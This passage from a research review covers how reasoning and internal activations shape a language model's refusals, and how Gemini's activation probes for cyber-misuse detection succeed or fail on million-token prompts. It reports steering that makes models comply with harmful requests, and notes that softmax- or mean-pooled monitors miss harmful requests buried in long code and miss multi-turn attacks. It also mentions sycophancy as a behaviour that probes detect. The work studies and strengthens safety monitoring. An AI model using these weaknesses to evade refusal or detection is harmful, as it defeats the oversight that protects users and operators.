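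Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the activations from that of the written text. They used the distilled Llama model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses:

| Steering away from refusal | Chain of thought | Complied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0 |
| Yes | Original | 39 |
| Yes | None | 70 |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94 |
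| No | Rewritten under steering | 48 |

The last row differed from the first only in the text of the reasoning, yet the model complied with almost half the requests. Since replacing the reasoning changed the model's decisions, the reasoning was not just an account of decisions already made.

Yang and colleagues take the rise from 39% to 70% as evidence that the original reasoning reinforces refusal. That is plausible, but they report no result for removing the reasoning without steering, so removing it could account for some of the rise by itself.

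### Three directions in GPT-OSS-120B

A 2026 study, *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, proposes a mechanism for how reasoning and a first impression combine. It identifies three directions in GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's larger open reasoning model:

- **Harmfulness** tracks how harmful the request seems before the model reasons. Steering along it changed behaviour smoothly, but strong steering damaged the model's abilities.
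- **Refusal** separated refusals from compliance best when the researchers only read the activations. Steering along it was unreliable and sent the model into endless deliberation.
- **Mismatch** tracks whether the prompt and the reasoning fit together. Steering it down made the model comply abruptly, while steering it up produced self-doubt and repetitive loops.

The researchers also replaced the model's reasoning with harmless reasoning. When they combined this with steering along the mismatch direction, the model complied with harmful requests that it had refused under either change alone. They conclude that the mismatch signal controls whether the reasoning can override the first impression.

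One way to write the proposal is

$$S = h + g\,r,$$

where $h$ is the harm score from the first impression, $r$ is what the reasoning adds or subtracts, and $g$ is how far the model trusts its reasoning. Suppose the threshold is zero, the first impression scores +3 and the reasoning scores −4. With $g = 0.5$ the total is +1 and the model refuses. With $g = 1$ it is −1 and the model complies.

The result of the combined experiment can be explained without such a gate. If harmless reasoning and steering each lower the harm score by a fixed amount, together they can take it below a threshold that neither reaches alone. It is also odd that lowering the mismatch signal alone should cause compliance. If the model's reasoning identifies a request as harmful, giving that reasoning more weight ought to make the model refuse.

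Reasoning that supports refusal would provide a better test. A request might seem innocent at first, with a score of −3, until the reasoning uncovers a danger, with a score of +4. Raising $g$ from 0.5 to 1 would move the total from −1 to +1, so the model would switch to refusing. If the steering simply pushes towards compliance, the model would keep complying.

### How far reasoning changes the decision

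Ri and colleagues tested whether reasoning changes a model's decision to refuse or comply by sampling 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Reasoning therefore acted more like a shift in the threshold for refusing than like a better judgement of harm.

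For most plainly worded requests, the reasoning mostly describes an outcome that was already very likely. For requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance, the reasoning is part of the decision, and a randomly chosen opening sentence can determine whether the model refuses. There is less evidence that the model makes a separate second decision. A model that writes that a request is dangerous has recognised the harm, but it may have been going to comply all along.

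Reasoning probably helps most when the answer isn't obvious from the prompt. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that models reach the answers to easy recall questions long before their written reasoning reveals them, while on harder questions the answer emerges as they reason. Requests whose harmful aim has to be inferred resemble the harder questions, which fits the GPT-oss models' large gains on such requests when they reasoned for longer.

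## A misuse detector built on Gemini's internal signals

Engineers who build a misuse detector choose its pooling rule, whereas researchers have to infer a language model's own rule from its behaviour. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described how they chose a rule for probes designed to detect cyberattack requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash but are separate from the model's own decision to refuse, so Gemini can refuse a request that a probe misses or answer one that a probe would flag.

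A probe takes little extra compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. Training one on long prompts takes a lot of computing resources, however, because a million-token prompt produces a million sets of activations. The researchers therefore trained most of their probes on about 3,200 mostly short prompts and tested whether they still worked on long ones.

The researchers made the long test prompts by placing a request before, after or among large collections of code. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers set each probe's threshold using only short prompts, and counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare in real traffic.

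### Five ways to pool the tokens

The **mean probe** gives every token a harm score and averages the scores. With $x_j$ as the activations at token $j$ and $w$ as a learned list of weights,

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

The **attention probe** first passes the activations through a small network, which turns $x_j$ into $y_j$. Each of its heads $h$ has a learned vector $q_h$ for relevance and another, $v_h$, for harm:

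$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h}\frac{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}\,(v_h^\top y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}}.$$

This is the same softmax weighting that attention uses inside the model.

The **moving-average probe** comes from earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. It keeps the weights of a trained mean probe but scores the text differently:

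$$m_j = 0.5\,w^\top x_j + 0.5\,m_{j-1}, \qquad f_{\text{moving}} = \max_j m_j.$$

Each token counts half as much as the one after it, so the score reflects the most alarming short stretch of text.

**MultiMax** replaces the softmax with a maximum in each head and adds up the results:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_h \max_j\, v_h^\top y_j.$$

MultiMax takes a maximum within each head and sums across heads, so extra copies of a cue add nothing, but different cues can add up if different heads respond to them. Similarly, variety mattered more than repetition in Chu and colleagues' translation experiments.

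The **rolling-window probe** takes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. For a single head, with attention weights $a_j$ and harm values $v_j$,

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}, \qquad f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \bar{v}_t.$$

Suppose that one token in a 900,000-token prompt has a harm score of 0.9 and all the others score zero. If the harmful token's relevance score is 5 above the rest, single-headed versions of the probes give these results:

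| Probe | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.000001 |
| Attention | 0.00015 |
| Moving average | 0.45 |
| Rolling window | 0.85 |
| MultiMax | 0.9 |

The moving-average, rolling-window and MultiMax probes would give the same scores in a ten-token prompt. The scores from the mean and attention probes shrink as the prompt grows.

### Missed attacks and false alarms in long prompts

The test results follow this pattern. One probe in the table used softmax attention in training but a hard maximum for scoring. The last column gives $d'$, calculated from the two error rates. A higher value means the probe separates harmful from harmless prompts better.

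| Probe | Attacks missed (%) | False alarms on ordinary prompts (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Moving average | 1.7 | 13.5 | 3.2 |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Attention-trained, hard maximum | 0.0 | 44.0 | 3.0 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, which would mean the rolling-window probe missed seven. On short prompts, each of the six probes missed between 8% and 15% of attacks, so the probes differ widely only on long prompts.

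In the paper's results, the attention probe raised no false alarms and missed most of the attacks. This contradicts a passage in the paper that says attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts.

The cleanest comparison is between the two attention-trained probes, which had the same training. Replacing the softmax with a maximum cut missed attacks from 87.9% to zero. The mean and moving-average probes also shared their training, and switching from the first to the second cut missed attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%. The activations must therefore have contained the evidence of harm, which the softmax and the mean diluted.

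The error rates also depend on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues repeated the analysis with missed attacks counting only a fifth as much, which favours higher thresholds. The false alarm rate of the attention-trained probe with a hard maximum fell from 44% to 3.8%, while its rate of missed attacks rose only to 2.2%. Much of the 44% was therefore due to the threshold rather than the hard maximum.

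A lower threshold for long prompts might also improve the attention probe. If its scores follow the bell curves that $d'$ assumes, it would catch about two thirds of the attacks with false alarms on 5% of ordinary prompts. The mean probe would still catch only about 8%, because it hardly separates attacks from ordinary prompts. These are rough estimates, since the paper doesn't report how the scores were distributed.

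### Why a maximum raises more false alarms as text grows

Every extra token gives a maximum another chance to cross the threshold by accident. If a harmless token crosses it with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% in a 1,000-token prompt and about 59% in a 900,000-token prompt. To keep that chance at 1% in the longer prompt, $p$ would have to fall to about one in 90 million. This would require a higher threshold, which would let more of the milder attacks through.

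Real tokens aren't independent, so false alarms grow more slowly than this. Much of a large code collection is repetitive, and a probe that doesn't flag one configuration file probably won't flag the next. The attention-trained probe with a hard maximum raised false alarms on 1.9% of short ordinary prompts and 44% of long ones. About 30 independent chances at 1.9% would also give 44%, but the long prompts contained far more text than 30 short ones.

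The rolling window reduces false alarms because it averages a stray high-scoring token with its neighbours. A harmful request usually has several suspicious tokens close together, so averaging lowers its score less. A stray token can still cause a false alarm if the attention weights give it most of the influence within its window.

An automated search found similar designs. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. It rediscovered MultiMax early on. Its final design keeps both the highest and the lowest value of each feature, so one strong sign of harmlessness can offset a sign of harm, however much neutral text surrounds them.

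The final AlphaEvolve design missed 4.8% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.7% of ordinary long prompts. The search used some long prompts to compare designs, so this result isn't a pure test of how well a probe trained on short prompts works on long ones.

### Training on long prompts

Softmax attention can avoid dilution. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in the training data, an attention probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. Training required 22 times the resources, largely because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

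A harmful token needs a relevance score about 14 higher than the rest to hold 60% of the attention among 900,000 tokens, compared with about 5 higher among 100 tokens. Training only on short prompts puts little pressure on a probe to learn the larger gap. Training on long prompts adds that pressure, though the paper doesn't report whether the relevance scores changed in this way.

Attention probes worked well when the training and test texts were similar. On a range of text-classification tasks with another model, Gemma-2 9B, they and AlphaEvolve's designs scored highest, slightly ahead of MultiMax. The attention probe's failure on long attacks therefore comes from the combination of softmax weighting and training on much shorter prompts.

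### Attacks that develop over a conversation

The designs that worked best on long prompts weren't the best at catching attacks spread over several turns. In this test, each attack began with harmless or ambiguous questions about computer security and became openly malicious. The harmless conversations covered similar subjects without becoming malicious.

| Probe | Attacks missed (%) | False alarms on harmless security conversations (%) | $d'$ |
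|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-trained, hard maximum | 2.7 | 70.5 | 1.4 |
| Moving average | 5.4 | 75.4 | 0.9 |
| Rolling-window attention | 26.3 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| MultiMax | 30.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 33.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Attention | 35.9 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Mean | 63.3 | 8.2 | 1.0 |

The hard maximum and the moving average missed the fewest attacks, but largely because they flagged conversations too readily, including most of the harmless ones. AlphaEvolve's early design and MultiMax were best at telling attacks from harmless conversations, though they missed about a third of the attacks.

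Small differences in this table mean little. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 harmless conversations, in which case one conversation would change the false-alarm rate by 1.6 points. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, and more of them might have changed the ranking.

Every attack eventually became explicit, so a probe could catch it from one late turn. The test therefore doesn't show which design best combines evidence from mildly suspicious turns when the attacker never states the aim.

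### Later detectors for long text

A detector can use the maximum token score without producing many false alarms in long text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built probes for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. Their system flags a session if any token's score crosses the threshold. Their main probe uses a small *recurrent network*, which updates a fixed-size memory at each token and can learn what to keep from earlier text.

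The detector flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which were up to 1.02 million tokens long. A probe that scores each token separately flagged 0.65%, and one with softmax attention flagged 1.62%. Longer sessions still gave the probes more opportunities for false alarms.

Including sessions of up to 221,000 tokens in the training examples probably helped. So did putting most weight on the highest-scoring tokens in each passage during training, which reduces accidental high scores in harmless text. The researchers also set the threshold using whole sessions, so it already accounted for the many chances of a false alarm in each session.

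The recurrent probe was also better than the attention probe at locating harmful passages. It caught 93.1% of them and wrongly flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, while the attention probe caught 88.4% and wrongly flagged 16.7%. Its advantage was much smaller in classifying whole sessions as harmful or harmless.

Dilution also affects separate safety classifiers that read the text directly. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 such classifiers on harmful passages surrounded by Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, their detection rate fell from 76% to 25%. When the researchers filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage, it fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the decline therefore came from the harmless text rather than from length alone.

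In six of the classifiers, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the text became about 128 times longer. A plain average would have diluted the passage much more, but this drop was still enough to change many verdicts. Hiding everything except the harmful passage raised detection from 48% to 70%. Showing an equally long piece of harmless text instead lowered it to 24%, so shortening the prompt alone didn't explain the improvement.

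### When averaging works as well or better

The best pooling rule depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared several rules on Llama-3.1-8B by measuring how often a probe scored a conversation with the target behaviour higher than one without it.

The best mean probe ranked 77.4% of new pairs correctly when recognising *high-stakes* conversations, in which the model's advice could have serious consequences. The attention probe ranked 75.5% correctly, and the better of two probes that read only the last token ranked 68.7% correctly. The stakes usually depend on the whole situation, so the evidence is spread over many tokens.

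Averaging across tokens was the worst choice for detecting *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. The sycophantic and honest replies in these examples began with the same words and differed mainly near the end, so averaging diluted the difference. A last-token probe ranked 87.9% of pairs correctly.

Averaging activations can also work well for detecting unsafe answers. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to predict whether a classifier would label a model's answer unsafe. Probes that averaged activations over the whole answer correctly ranked 96.5% of pairs of safe and unsafe answers on one dataset and 88.6% on another, after training on only 600 prompts from each.

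Two other comparisons show how much the task matters. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested probes on texts of at most 512 tokens, where dilution has less room to act:

| Pooling in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) | Pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Last token | 95.2 |
| Mean over the response | 93.2 |
| Maximum | 88.5 |
| Mean over all tokens | 85.3 |

The mean did much better when it excluded the prompt, so the choice of which tokens to average mattered more than the choice between a mean and a maximum.

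In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) looked for factual errors, which often occupy a small part of a long answer. On long answers from two models, taking the maximum of each internal feature either beat taking the mean or tied with it, so the maximum isn't always better even when the evidence is local.

Pooling also can't compensate for every change in the activations. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that probes reading many positions lost at most half a percentage point when typos affected one part of a text, but even attention and maximum pooling lost about 3.8 points when typos were spread throughout.

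These results are consistent with the Gemini findings, because most of the texts were much shorter or had more widely spread evidence. A plain average is poorly suited to extreme cases of concentrated evidence, such as one harmful request among 900,000 tokens of code.

### What carries over to refusal

The Gemini probes show that a model's activations can still contain information about harm when the prompt is very long, and that whether a detector uses this information depends on its pooling rule. When a model fails to refuse a long harmful prompt, a lack of such information in its activations is therefore a less likely explanation.

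When the request comes before the code, any signs of harm in the request's activations survive, because information flows only forwards and the code can't change them. When the request follows the code, the code could change its activations, so finding harm there is more informative. The test included both positions, and the rolling-window probe missed only seven attacks in total.

Gemini still has a harder task than the probe. A probe can read the activations at the request's tokens directly and take the highest score. To refuse before it starts its answer, Gemini has to use attention to move the same information to the end of the prompt. A successful probe therefore shows that the information was available, but not that it reached the position where Gemini begins its reply.

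Kramár and colleagues also asked Gemini models to classify the prompts, to test whether a language model can combine the evidence when told to look for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones, so length didn't noticeably weaken its detection. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. Some models can therefore recognise a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the test didn't measure whether they would refuse it.
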